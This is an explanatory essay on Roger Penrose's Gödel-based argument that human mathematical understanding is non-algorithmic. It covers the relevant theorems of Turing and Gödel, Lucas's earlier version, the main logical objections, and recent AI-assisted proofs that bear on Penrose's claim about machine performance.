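# Penrose's claim that human understanding is non-algorithmic, and what AI results in geometry and mathematics show about it

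## What does Penrose claim, and what did Gödel and Turing prove?

Roger Penrose, a British mathematical physicist who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on black holes, holds that human understanding is non-algorithmic, meaning that no computer program could reproduce it in full. His argument, made in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and reworked in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), rests mainly on theorems that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. Most of the logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument think it fails, though they disagree about where. Meanwhile, computers have begun to prove theorems that had defeated every human mathematician. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He wrote that Claude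 "far outpaced me near the finish line". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified the result. Lean is a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists the Riemann result beside a proof, also made with heavy AI assistance, that the equations for an ideal fluid can break down in finite time.

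Penrose (1990), summarising his first book for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, held that mental states depend on the same physical laws that govern inanimate objects. He inferred that some of those laws must be non-algorithmic, and he expected to find them at the poorly understood border between quantum and classical physics. In his view, a law can be definite and mathematical without being computable.

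### Algorithms and the halting problem

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, such as long division, that a person or a machine can follow without using judgement. Turing made the idea exact in 1936 with an imaginary device, the Turing machine. It has a tape of unlimited length that carries 0s and 1s, a finite number of internal states, and a fixed, finite list of instructions. At each step the machine reads the one symbol in front of it. The symbol and the current state together determine which instruction it follows, and that instruction specifies what to write in that place, which state to enter next, and whether to move left, move right or halt.

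Alonzo Church, Stephen Kleene, Emil Post and other logicians of the time proposed definitions that looked quite different, but all of them covered exactly the same procedures. This agreement is a large part of the case for the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine could carry out any mechanical procedure. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, accepts the thesis in that form, but treats it as a separate question whether the physical universe has the same limits.

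A list of instructions is a string of symbols, so one Turing machine can take another's instructions as its input and imitate it. Turing described a universal machine that can imitate every other, and an ordinary computer is a universal machine with a limited tape. Everything that runs on a computer is therefore an algorithm in Turing's sense, including a neural network whose designers cannot explain how it reaches its answers. Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, counted neural networks and genetic algorithms among the computational procedures that his argument covers.

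Some programs stop and others run for ever. For example, a program that searches for an odd number divisible by two never stops. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program stops on that input. Turing proved that no algorithm solves it. Suppose a program H did. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to determine whether P stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping for ever if H's output is "stops" and stopping if it is "never stops". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts for it. H is wrong in this case, so no program can solve the halting problem.

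Turing proved that no single algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it stops. People often take this to mean that for certain programs nobody can find out, a reading Penrose corrected in 1990. For any one program, there is trivially an algorithm that gives the right answer, either the one that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no". The difficulty is telling which to trust. The same goes for other families of questions that mathematicians have since shown to be non-algorithmic, such as whether a given set of polygonal tiles can cover the whole plane, or whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

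### Formal systems and Gödel's theorems

A formal system F is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, precise enough for a machine to check whether a given string of symbols is a proof. Examples include Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for mathematical induction; Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of ordinary mathematics; and the rules inside Lean. Formal systems and algorithms are nearly the same thing. A program can go through all possible strings of symbols, check whether each is a proof in F, and print the theorem each proof establishes. Conversely, any program that prints mathematical statements defines a formal system with those statements as its axioms.

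F is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. It is consistent if it never proves both. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Consistency depends only on which strings of symbols F can produce, whereas soundness also depends on what they mean. A sound system is always consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may still prove falsehoods.

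David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the early twentieth century, hoped for a consistent and complete formal system for all of mathematics. In 1931 Gödel proved that no such system exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives his two theorems as follows:

- The first incompleteness theorem: if F is a consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic, then there are statements in F's own language that F can neither prove nor disprove.
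- The second incompleteness theorem: if F is such a system, then F cannot prove that F is consistent.

Each condition is necessary. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication falls below the required amount, and Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that it has a consistent and complete set of axioms. The set of all true statements of arithmetic is also consistent and complete, but no machine can check whether a given statement belongs to it, so it does not count as a formal system.

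Turing's result shows why something like the first theorem has to hold. Suppose F were sound, complete, and able to express every statement of the form "this computation halts". A program could then test whether a computation halts by listing the theorems of F until either "it halts" or "it never halts" appeared. One of them would appear because F is complete, and it would be true because F is sound. The program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

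Gödel's theorem requires a weaker condition on F than soundness. His original proof assumed omega-consistency, which is somewhat stronger than plain consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for it in 1936. Early printings of *Shadows of the Mind* wrongly treated the omega-consistency of F as equivalent to the unprovable statement in Gödel's proof. The logician Solomon Feferman was among those who caught the mistake, and Penrose conceded it in 1996. He replaced omega-consistency with the statement that F is consistent, which left his main argument unchanged.

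Stating the second theorem inside F requires turning "F is consistent" into a statement about whole numbers. Gödel did this by assigning a number to every formula and every proof, so that the consistency of F becomes the claim that no number has a certain arithmetical property. This claim is G(F), the Gödel sentence of F. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen 1998) explains that the second theorem follows from the first because F can itself prove that if F is consistent, then the unprovable statement of the first theorem is true. If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove that statement too, which the first theorem rules out.

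The second theorem also gives an example of a system that is consistent but not sound. A consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "F is inconsistent" produces no contradiction. The enlarged system is not sound, because the new axiom is false.

Gödel showed that for each system there is a statement that this system cannot prove. He did not discover truths that no proof can ever reach, as popular accounts often suggest. If G(F), the Gödel sentence of F, is added to F as an axiom, the new system proves G(F) in one line. The new system has a Gödel sentence of its own, which a further system proves, and so on without end. Penrose recalled in 1996 that as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53 he had worried that some mathematical truths might be closed to human reason. A lecture course on logic relieved him of the worry by convincing him that Gödel had shown how to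 go beyond any system of rules that one has reason to trust. But the theorems leave open whether some statements lie beyond every method that people could ever come to accept, and a defender of the view that minds are computers can say that such statements exist.

Another limit, central to much of the later dispute, is that the theorem is conditional: *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true and F cannot prove it. If F is inconsistent, G(F) is false, and F proves it anyway, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Penrose's argument, in its simplest form, is that people who trust F can see that G(F) is true, and so can do something that F cannot. His critics ask whether people see that G(F) is true, or only that it follows from the consistency of F.

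### Never-halts statements

Penrose confines his argument to never-halts statements, meaning claims that a particular computation never stops. Logicians call them Π1 sentences, and Penrose calls them P-sentences. A good example is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. A program can check the even numbers in order from 4, trying every way of splitting each into two primes, and halt if it reaches one that can't be split. The program runs for ever exactly if the conjecture is true.

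Goldbach's conjecture was still open on 4 December 2026, when the preprint *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) treated it as unproved. According to *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese technology news article, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker statement, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two whole numbers which each have an odd number of prime factors. Penrose's own examples in 2012 were Fermat's last theorem and Lagrange's theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. Many famous problems lack this form, at least on the face of it. A program that looks for pairs of primes that differ by 2 will run forever whether or not there are infinitely many such pairs, so its failure to stop does not settle the question.

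If a program halts, running it for long enough will disprove the claim that it never does. But if the claim is true, running the program can't establish it, and a proof has to come from somewhere else. If somebody showed that Peano arithmetic could neither prove nor disprove Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture would have to be true. A counterexample would be a particular even number, and Peano arithmetic could disprove the conjecture by verifying a finite check on that number.

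If a formal system F is consistent and strong enough to verify any calculation that finishes, every never-halts statement it proves is true. If F proved that a program never halts and the program did halt, F could verify that too, and would contradict itself. A consistent system may still prove falsehoods of other kinds, as the system with the axiom "F is inconsistent" does. Penrose used the result about never-halts statements in 1996, when Feferman complained that he had used "sound" in two senses. His argument requires only the narrow sense, soundness for never-halts statements, which amounts to consistency for a system of reasonable strength.

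G(F) is itself a statement that a program never halts. The program prints the theorems of F and halts if it ever prints both a statement and its negation. Penrose also has a philosophical reason for limiting himself to statements of this sort. Mathematicians disagree over whether claims about very large infinite sets are true or false in any absolute sense, but few doubt that a given program either halts or does not.

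### Four viewpoints and three claims

*Shadows of the Mind* opens with four positions on minds and computers, which Penrose labels A, B, C and D. They differ on whether a computation could simulate the brain's physical activity and whether such a simulation would be aware of anything.

| Viewpoint | Could a computation simulate the brain's activity? | Would the simulation be aware? | How would the simulated person behave? |
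|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes; carrying out the right computation is enough | Just like the real one |
| B | Yes | No; awareness needs the brain's physical action | Just like the real one |
| C (Penrose) | No | No | Unlike the real one, given long enough questioning |
| D | Science of any kind cannot explain awareness | Science cannot settle it | No definite prediction |

A is the view that Penrose calls "strong AI" and associates with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. B is the view of the philosopher John Searle, whose best-known argument imagines a man in a locked room who correctly answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, though he understands no Chinese. Penrose found this argument persuasive for simple programs but not conclusive for vastly more complicated ones. He thought B was tenable but did little to explain why brains should have awareness when computers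 lack it. A reviewer for Plus magazine described D as religious mysticism, and Penrose rejects it because he thinks the mind is a subject for science.

A and B disagree only about inner experience, not about anything an observer could record, so no conversation, examination or mathematical proof could decide between them. C includes a prediction about behaviour. Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, quotes Penrose's expectation that a robot's lack of consciousness "ought ultimately to reveal itself" if the interrogation goes on long enough. Penrose sets no time limit, so a machine that does well in one examination has not refuted the prediction, and he has also qualified it. In 1990 he guessed that no algorithmic computer would properly pass the Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a computer from a person by written questions,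 but he added "at least not in the foreseeable future" and admitted that he had been vague about what a proper pass would be. In 1996 he wrote that a computer without understanding would "at least in most cases" be found out. He had also granted in 1990 that, for want of a better criterion, the case for taking success in the test as a sign of understanding is "fairly strong".

Penrose makes three claims. The first, about understanding, is that mathematicians are not running an algorithm when they see that something is true. The second, about physics, is that brain activity includes something no computer could simulate. The third, about performance, is that machines will always fall short somewhere in what they can do. Penrose often moves between these claims as if they must all be true or all be false, but Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, showed that this is not so.

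Maudlin illustrates the first gap with the planets. A planet does not follow an algorithm to move along its orbit, yet its motion is computable, and astronomers simulate it. In the same way, mathematicians might reach their conclusions without following any algorithm while their brains obey wholly computable laws. So the claim about physics does not follow from the claim about understanding, and Maudlin thinks Penrose conflates the two.

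The other gap is between physics and performance. Maudlin imagines a super-mathematician who settles whether every whole number is the sum of four squares by checking all of the infinitely many numbers one by one. No Turing machine can do that, but one can print the correct answer, "yes", and can reach it through Lagrange's proof. A process that no computer can simulate may therefore have an output that a computer can match. Conversely, if no computer could match what a mathematician produces, then none could simulate the physics that produces it. This makes the performance claim the most ambitious of the three. It is also the one that AI results in mathematics can most directly count against. Refuting it would not refute the claims about understanding and physics, but it would remove their most testable consequence.

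*Shadows of the Mind* leaves it unclear how firmly Penrose holds the claim about performance. Maudlin collected passages on both sides. In one, Penrose presents his arguments as a powerful case against even a mindless simulation of everything a mind outwardly does. In another, he denies having shown that simulating the output is impossible, since a computer might get it right by luck, though he calls the odds against that "absurdly enormous". He has been blunter about the outward performance of machines that learn. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, he said it was "simply wrong" that neural networks, given enough training, would begin to develop "qualities which look like human understanding".

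## How does Penrose argue from Gödel's theorem to non-algorithmic understanding?

### From Turing to Lucas

The idea that the theorems of the 1930s set minds apart from machines is older than Penrose's books. According to Big Questions Online's *What Did Turing Establish About the Limits of Computers* (2013), Gödel drew this conclusion in a 1939 lecture in the United States, where he said that no machine would ever replace the human mind. Turing examined the idea, which he called the "mathematical objection" to thinking machines, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the paper that proposed the Turing test. He granted that for any given machine there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer, but replied that nobody had proved people free of the same limitation. He added that a person who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, and that there may be a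 cleverer one.

Gödel returned to the subject on 26 December 1951, when he gave the American Mathematical Society's Gibbs Lecture at Brown University. This time he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems in arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof a human mind could ever find would settle them. If some machine printed exactly the arithmetical truths that people could ever prove, its Gödel sentence would be true, but no person could ever prove it. Gödel believed the first alternative but did not claim to have established it, and the logician Wilfried Sieg notes that he was still trying to argue for it in 1972. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), Lucas and Penrose went further than Gödel and held that the mind is never a machine.

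The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961) opened *Minds, Machines and Goedel* with the claim that Gödel's theorem disproves "Mechanism", the view that minds can be explained as machines. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, recalled that he had written the earlier paper in the wake of Turing's 1950 paper. Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but Lucas preferred Gödel's because it raises questions about truth.

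The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes Lucas's method as a kind of contest. An opponent names a machine that is supposed to be equivalent to a human mind. Lucas writes down the formal system that corresponds to the machine, constructs its Gödel sentence, and sees that the sentence is true although the machine cannot produce it. If the opponent adds the sentence, the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas starts again. He claimed only that one such difference is enough to show that a mind is not that particular machine, not that minds are better than machines in general.

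Penrose's argument concerns the methods of proof that mathematicians share, whereas Lucas defends an individual mind against one proposed machine at a time. Penrose (1996) complained that critics kept rewriting his argument as a puzzle about what would happen if he came across his own personal algorithm.

### The computation that A cannot settle

Penrose starts the main derivation in *Shadows of the Mind* from Turing's machines, an approach Lucas had passed over. The physicist Henry Stapp set out the derivation in numbered steps in *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*. It resembles Turing's proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem, with the important difference that the algorithm is allowed to give no answer.

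Penrose begins by numbering every program that takes a single whole number as input: C_0, C_1, C_2 and so on. Each program is a finite string of symbols, so a mechanical rule can turn programs into numbers and back. C_q(n) stands for program number q running on input n. In Stapp's example, C_7 looks for the smallest whole number that is not the sum of n squares, where 0 counts as a square. On input 3 it halts at 7, which needs four squares. On input 4 it never halts, because every whole number is the sum of four squares, as Lagrange proved.

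Now suppose that someone has gathered all the methods mathematicians have for showing that computations never halt into one algorithm, A. It takes the two numbers q and n, and it halts only when it has established that C_q(n) never halts. In other words:

*If A(q, n) halts, then C_q(n) never halts.*

A is sound if this condition holds for every q and n. Even if A is sound and C_q(n) never halts, A may run forever without establishing this, just as mathematicians may work on a problem for centuries without solving it. The rest of the argument takes five steps.

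1. Set q equal to n. The condition becomes: if A(n, n) halts, then C_n(n) never halts.
2. A(n, n) depends on only one number, n, so it is one of the programs in the list. Call its number k. Then C_k(n) and A(n, n) are the same computation, whatever n is.
3. Set n equal to k. Then C_k(k) and A(k, k) are the same computation.
4. The condition, for q and n both equal to k, is that if A(k, k) halts, then C_k(k) never halts. Since the two are the same, this amounts to: if C_k(k) halts, then C_k(k) never halts.
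5. So C_k(k) cannot halt. Neither can A(k, k), which means that A never establishes that C_k(k) never halts.

A very crude version of A illustrates this. Let A(q, n) search the text of program q for an instruction to halt. If it finds none, A halts, correctly, since a program with no such instruction cannot stop. If it finds one, A loops forever. This A is sound, though it misses many programs that never halt. C_k is then the program that takes a number n and searches the text of program n in this way. Its own text includes an instruction to halt, for use when a search finds nothing. When C_k runs on its own number, k, it finds that instruction and loops forever. So C_k(k) never halts, and anyone who understands A can see why, but A cannot establish this because it halts only for programs with no instruction to halt.

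With a better A, the reasoning is the same and only k changes. In *Shadows*, Penrose considers the reply that a computer could follow the five steps too. He agrees that finding k from A is purely mechanical. But a robot that added the new fact to its rules, or even the whole procedure for obtaining such facts, would then be running a different algorithm, with a different k. Since A was supposed to contain every method from the start, Penrose calls it "cheating" to change A halfway through.

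### "Knowably sound"

Penrose concludes from this that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm in order to ascertain mathematical truth", a claim he labels G in *Shadows*. An algorithm is knowably sound if the people said to be using it could identify it and see that it never leads them to a falsehood. If mathematicians used such an algorithm, they could work out its k and, because they trusted the algorithm, would have to accept that C_k(k) never halts. They would then know something that the algorithm, which is assumed to capture their methods, cannot establish.

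In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, a review of *Shadows*, the philosopher David Chalmers thought that G seemed correct and noted how cautiously Penrose had phrased it. Penrose was struck that none of his nine critics in 1996 had disputed it. One reason is that G is much weaker than the claim that mathematicians use no algorithm at all.

Suppose some program P generated exactly the never-halts statements that mathematicians could ever establish. The derivation gives a k for P as it does for any other program, and if P is sound, its C_k(k) never halts. G still allows P to exist, as long as mathematicians could never know that P is sound. They might check P's statements one at a time and accept each for good reasons, without ever being able to know that the next million would also be true. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a similarly limited conclusion from Lucas's argument: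 either no formal system captures human arithmetical ability, or one does and people cannot comprehend its specification.

Penrose granted in 2012 that one can argue that the Gödel reasoning alone does not show human insight to be non-algorithmic. In 1996 he listed three ways to avoid his conclusion: people might follow an algorithm that they cannot know, their mathematical understanding might be fundamentally unsound, or they might know the algorithm without being able to know that it is theirs. He called these "logical possibilities" and asked whether they were plausible. So most of his case for the stronger claim is about plausibility, and reasonable people can disagree about that much more than about the five steps above.

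### Seeing that something is true

Penrose gives a simple argument and a complicated one for the stronger claim, and says the simple one has always been good enough for him. The simple argument combines G with the belief that mathematicians are "really doing what they think they are doing". They think they accept a proof for reasons they can inspect and explain to one another. If they are right, all their methods are knowable, and since they also trust those methods, G implies that the methods are not an algorithm.

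The simple argument goes back to *The Emperor's New Mind*. *An undefended flank*, Jeremy Butterfield's 1990 commentary on that book, quotes Penrose's remark that mathematicians "do not bow down to the authority of some obscure rules". On Penrose's view, every step has to come down to something simple and obvious, and a hidden algorithm would be an obscure authority of this kind.

Penrose supports this with examples in which a picture makes a general truth plain. One of the simplest is a rectangle of dots with three rows of five, which can also be seen as five columns of three. Someone who imagines turning the rectangle on its side can see that a × b equals b × a for all whole numbers, including numbers far too large to draw.

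A richer example from *Shadows* involves the hexagonal numbers 1, 7, 19, 37, 61 and so on, which count the dots in a hexagonal pattern with one central dot surrounded by complete rings of 6, 12, 18 and more dots. Their running totals are 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the cubes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A program could keep adding hexagonal numbers and halt if it ever reached a total that was not a cube. The claim that every total is a cube is therefore a never-halts statement, and running the program cannot prove it.

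The picture shows that the first n hexagonal numbers add up to n³. Futility Closet's *Cube Route* (2024) explains that each hexagon can be read as a cube seen along the diagonal from corner to corner. In a solid cube with n small cubes along each edge, the layer covering three faces that meet at a corner forms the nth hexagonal pattern when seen from far away along that diagonal. When n is 3, for example, the layer consists of three walls of 9 small cubes, which makes 27. This counts the cubes on each of the three shared edges twice, so we subtract 3 for each edge and add back the corner cube, which leaves 19. Removing the layer leaves a solid cube with n − 1 small cubes along each edge, and repeating this until one small cube is left divides the original cube into the first n hexagonal numbers. A drawing by hexnet of the case 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64 colours each layer differently, which makes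 it easy to see that the method works for any n.

Penrose stresses that someone who understands such a picture sees at once why the totals must be cubes in all of the infinitely many cases, without applying a rule to any of them. The review of *Shadows* in *Plus* took him to mean that such insight leads mathematicians to conclusions that no step-by-step procedure could reach.

The hexagon example cannot show that much, because a computer can easily prove this theorem. The difference between n³ and (n − 1)³ is 3n² − 3n + 1, which is the nth hexagonal number, and the theorem follows by induction in Peano arithmetic. The example is better evidence that accepting a proof does not feel like following rules. Chalmers, in a commentary published alongside Butterfield's, objected that an algorithm might operate at a level too low for introspection to detect, as the computations in a neural network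 do. Penrose wrote the complicated argument for readers who take this possibility seriously.

### Three cases

Call the supposed algorithm behind human mathematical understanding F. *Shadows* divides the possibilities according to what people could know about it.

In the first case, people could know F and could also know that it was the algorithm they used. Since they trust their own methods, they would have to regard F as sound. F would then be knowably sound, which G rules out. The remaining way out is to say that human mathematical reasoning is unsound in principle, not just prone to occasional slips. Penrose reads Turing as having taken this position. Penrose himself replies that mathematicians can correct their errors by checking them against a standard of correct proof. Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem, for instance, supplied an important ingredient of the proof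 that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976. Penrose adds that if mathematical reasoning were unsound in principle, nearly all of detailed science would be undermined.

In the second case, people could know F, perhaps by coming across it in research, but could not know that it was theirs or that it was sound. Gödel had allowed that someone might discover such a "theorem-proving machine" empirically. Penrose points out that if it existed, we could use a well-understood method to construct from it a problem about whole-number solutions of an equation that no human could ever solve. The existence of such a problem is the second half of Gödel's either-or.

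Penrose grants that such a machine is logically possible, but he finds it very hard to believe in. He pictures F here as a formal system whose axioms and rules a mathematician could fully understand. People could check each axiom for themselves, so at least one rule would have to be one that nobody could justify, which Penrose calls "essentially dubious". Yet this rule would always have to lead to results that mathematicians could establish by other means. His argument that this is improbable is strongest if F is short and clear. The improbability is much less obvious for a program with millions of lines that somebody could write down but nobody could grasp as a whole, and some of his critics focus on such programs.

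In the third case, humans cannot know F. Penrose does not think that size alone would make F unknowable. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes deals with primes too large to write down anywhere in the observable universe, and in 2012 Penrose argued that a very complicated algorithm is likewise no obstacle in principle, as long as it is knowable. Since nobody can examine an unknowable algorithm, he asks instead how it could have come to exist, and considers natural selection and deliberate construction as possible answers.

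### Could evolution or engineers have produced the algorithm?

An algorithm for everything that mathematicians can understand would have to be extremely sophisticated. It would have to go beyond Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, for example, because people who trust that theory can apply Gödel's reasoning to it and obtain never-halts statements that it does not prove. Penrose also illustrates the point with a theorem that Reuben Goodstein published in 1944. The theorem concerns sequences that start from any whole number, written in base 2 with its exponents in base 2 as well. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in base 3 in the same way, then changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and it keeps growing for more steps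 than there are atoms in the observable universe. Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, although the statement is easy to understand and mathematicians can see that it is true.

Set theory proves Goodstein's theorem, so the example does not show that human beings can outdo every algorithm. Penrose uses it to show how much an evolved algorithm would have to contain. He argues that natural selection could not have favoured brains that contained all this, because our remote ancestors had no use for any of it. Selection could have favoured general understanding, which would have helped in many practical matters and turned out much later to work for mathematics too. He thinks that understanding requires awareness, and that awareness evolved because it was useful.

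Penrose argues that this general understanding could not itself be a simple algorithm, because people could then come to know it and the Gödel reasoning would apply to it directly. His evolutionary argument therefore depends on any such algorithm being either simple enough for people to know, or complicated and therefore too specialised to have evolved. A learner that starts out simple and becomes complicated through experience does not fit easily into either category.

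Penrose treats learning systems as a case of deliberate construction. He imagines engineers who use neural networks, genetic algorithms, random inputs and simulated environments to produce robots that are good at mathematics. The robots' final programs may be too complicated for anyone to understand, but the engineers know the mechanisms that produced them, much as the developers of today's language models know how they trained systems whose inner workings they cannot explain. Because these mechanisms, M, are computational, a computation can also generate all the statements of the form "this computation never halts" that the robots would ever assert with complete confidence. Those statements therefore make up a formal system, which Penrose calls Q(M), and a person could specify it without understanding any robot's brain.

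The robots can learn about M too. If they accept that M produced them, and trust what they assert with complete confidence, they should conclude that Q(M) is sound and that its Gödel sentence is true. But that sentence is not in Q(M), which was supposed to include everything they could assert with complete confidence. In several sections of *Shadows*, Penrose tries to rule out ways of avoiding this contradiction. He argues that chance plays no essential part in the robots' abilities, and that only a finite set of their assertions matters, so some computational procedure ought to be able to remove the mistakes. The robots are reasoning from a hypothesis about what they are, and Penrose develops this step into his second argument against computational minds, which begins with the supposition "I am F".

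Penrose also presented this argument as a dialogue between a robot called MJC and its maker, Albert Imperator. MJC is slightly better at mathematics than any human and knows exactly how Imperator built it. After working through the argument, MJC concludes that the only remaining explanation for its abilities is that God planted an algorithm in it through the random elements in its construction, and it goes mad.

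## Where do logicians say the argument fails?

Roman Kossak, introducing a set of journal essays on the subject, reports that logicians have thoroughly analysed the arguments of Lucas and Penrose and rejected them. Some of the critics share Penrose's conclusion. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, called a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but found no further grounds for that view in Penrose's reasoning. He and the other critics dispute how much follows from a correct statement of Gödel's theorem.

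### Only if F is consistent

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilary Putnam raised the simplest objection to Lucas in conversation, before Lucas had published his paper. It concerns the step where a mathematician is supposed to see a truth that F cannot prove. Gödel's theorem shows only that H, the unprovable sentence in his original proof, is true if F is consistent. Feferman points out that Peano arithmetic also proves this conditional, as well as the equivalence of H and G(F). A machine that works by the rules of F can therefore carry out Gödel's reasoning about itself. Neither the machine nor a person who knows only Gödel's theorem has the information that F is consistent.

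In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, Benacerraf (2003) asks in what sense Lucas can prove H when the machine, Maud, cannot. If "prove" means to derive H from Maud's axioms, Lucas can't do it either. If it means to derive H in some formal system, such as Maud's with H added as an axiom, Maud can verify that a derivation exists. Lucas needs an absolute kind of proof that belongs to no particular system, and Benacerraf finds little reason to believe that Lucas has one.

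Penrose replies that the point of a proof is to produce belief, so anyone who believes things because a system F proves them already believes that F is consistent. This is convincing for Peano arithmetic. Someone who thinks that its axioms are true of the whole numbers, and that its rules never lead from truths to falsehoods, has a good reason to accept its Gödel sentence.

Feferman doubts that the same reason is available for stronger systems. Seeing that the axioms of set theory are true requires supposing that they describe a definite universe of infinite sets, and Gödel said in a 1933 lecture that this presupposes "a kind of Platonism, which cannot satisfy any critical mind". Logicians often instead justify trust in a strong system by showing that it is consistent if some weaker or more transparent system is. So belief in G(F) can come from further mathematics rather than from insight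 into what F is about, and a machine with the further axioms can do that mathematics too.

Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026) shows that a machine can reproduce much of the ordinary reason for trusting Peano arithmetic. Any one proof is a finite list of formulas, so its formulas have a maximum complexity. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own formulas at once, but it can define truth for formulas up to any given level of complexity. Given a proof, Artemov's procedure uses the definition of truth for that proof's level of complexity to show, line by line, that every formula in it is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, the proof does not end in 0 = 1. A program can write out this argument for each proof in turn, and Peano arithmetic proves that the program always succeeds.

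Artemov concludes that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency in the sense Hilbert cared about, and that this undercuts Lucas and Penrose. The first conclusion depends on an informal judgement. Artemov notes that a trick program achieves the same formal result. It checks whether a given list of formulas is a proof of 0 = 1 and, if so, derives the desired answer from that contradiction, since anything follows from a contradiction. He excludes such tricks by requiring that the argument also make sense as ordinary mathematics, and argues that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem relies on the same kind of judgement.

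The conclusion about Penrose does not follow, because Peano arithmetic still cannot prove the single statement that a search through all its proofs never finds a contradiction, as Artemov says. Penrose's argument uses that statement, which says that the search never halts. But the result makes the supposed human advantage look smaller. People trust Peano arithmetic because every line of its proofs is true, and Peano arithmetic can show this for each proof separately. It cannot prove the single statement that this holds for all proofs.

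### Mathematicians make mistakes

One objection is that Gödel's theorem is about consistent systems, while people contradict themselves. Turing made a similar point when he remarked that nobody had proved people free of the machine's limitations. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995) made the objection at length in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*. (In *Shadows*, robots attach the star to claims they hold beyond doubt.) He accepts Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians are not using a knowably sound algorithm, but thinks it harmless to AI, because AI researchers need not assume that mathematicians use a sound one.

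McDermott's example is the proof of the four-colour theorem that Kempe published in 1879, which mathematicians accepted until Percy Heawood published the flaw in 1890. McDermott says that mathematics was in a state of contradiction for those eleven years. This overstates the case, because the theorem is true and mathematicians had merely accepted a bad proof of it. Gottlob Frege's system is a better example. Frege, a founder of modern logic, spent much of his career deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be laws of logic, but Bertrand Russell showed that the axioms were contradictory.

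Lucas had already replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", which people drop when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system proves every statement. McDermott answers that a computer program can also contradict itself without accepting every statement. He imagines one that responds to every statement P with "P and not-P", except that it correctly rejects the claim that the earth is flat. The program follows exact rules, which are consistent as a description of what the computer does next, but they are not axioms for the subjects it prints sentences about. So if someone showed McDermott a listing and told him it was the program of his own mind, he would have no reason to believe that its conclusions were always correct.

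When Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors, he means an idealised mathematician who establishes whatever people could establish in principle. He grants that even the whole community may fall short of this ideal. The logician Peter Koellner also frames the question as a comparison of the mathematical outputs of an idealised human mind and an idealised machine. This idealisation is partly fair, since a Turing machine has unlimited time and tape and the mathematician should have them too.

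Removing all error, however, makes the ideal mathematician sound by definition. The argument needs soundness, and real mathematicians have not been shown to have it. Even if the argument shows that the ideal is non-algorithmic, algorithmic creatures may still aim at it. Penrose considers this possibility in his 1996 reply and admits that it may not seem unreasonable, but he asks how mere computational entities could have access to an ideal that lies beyond computation.

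A simple program shows one way the argument can fail. Asked whether a computation ever stops, it immediately answers "never", then runs the computation and changes its answer if the computation stops. It makes at most one mistake on each question and always corrects it, so its final answers are all true. Although the program is an ordinary algorithm, no algorithm can list exactly the computations for which its final answer is "never", because such a list would solve the halting problem. Penrose could object that the program cannot establish that a "never" is final, whereas a mathematician with a proof knows that it is. This difference is real, but it makes the argument depend on the reliability of feeling certain, and Frege felt certain of axioms that turned out to be inconsistent.

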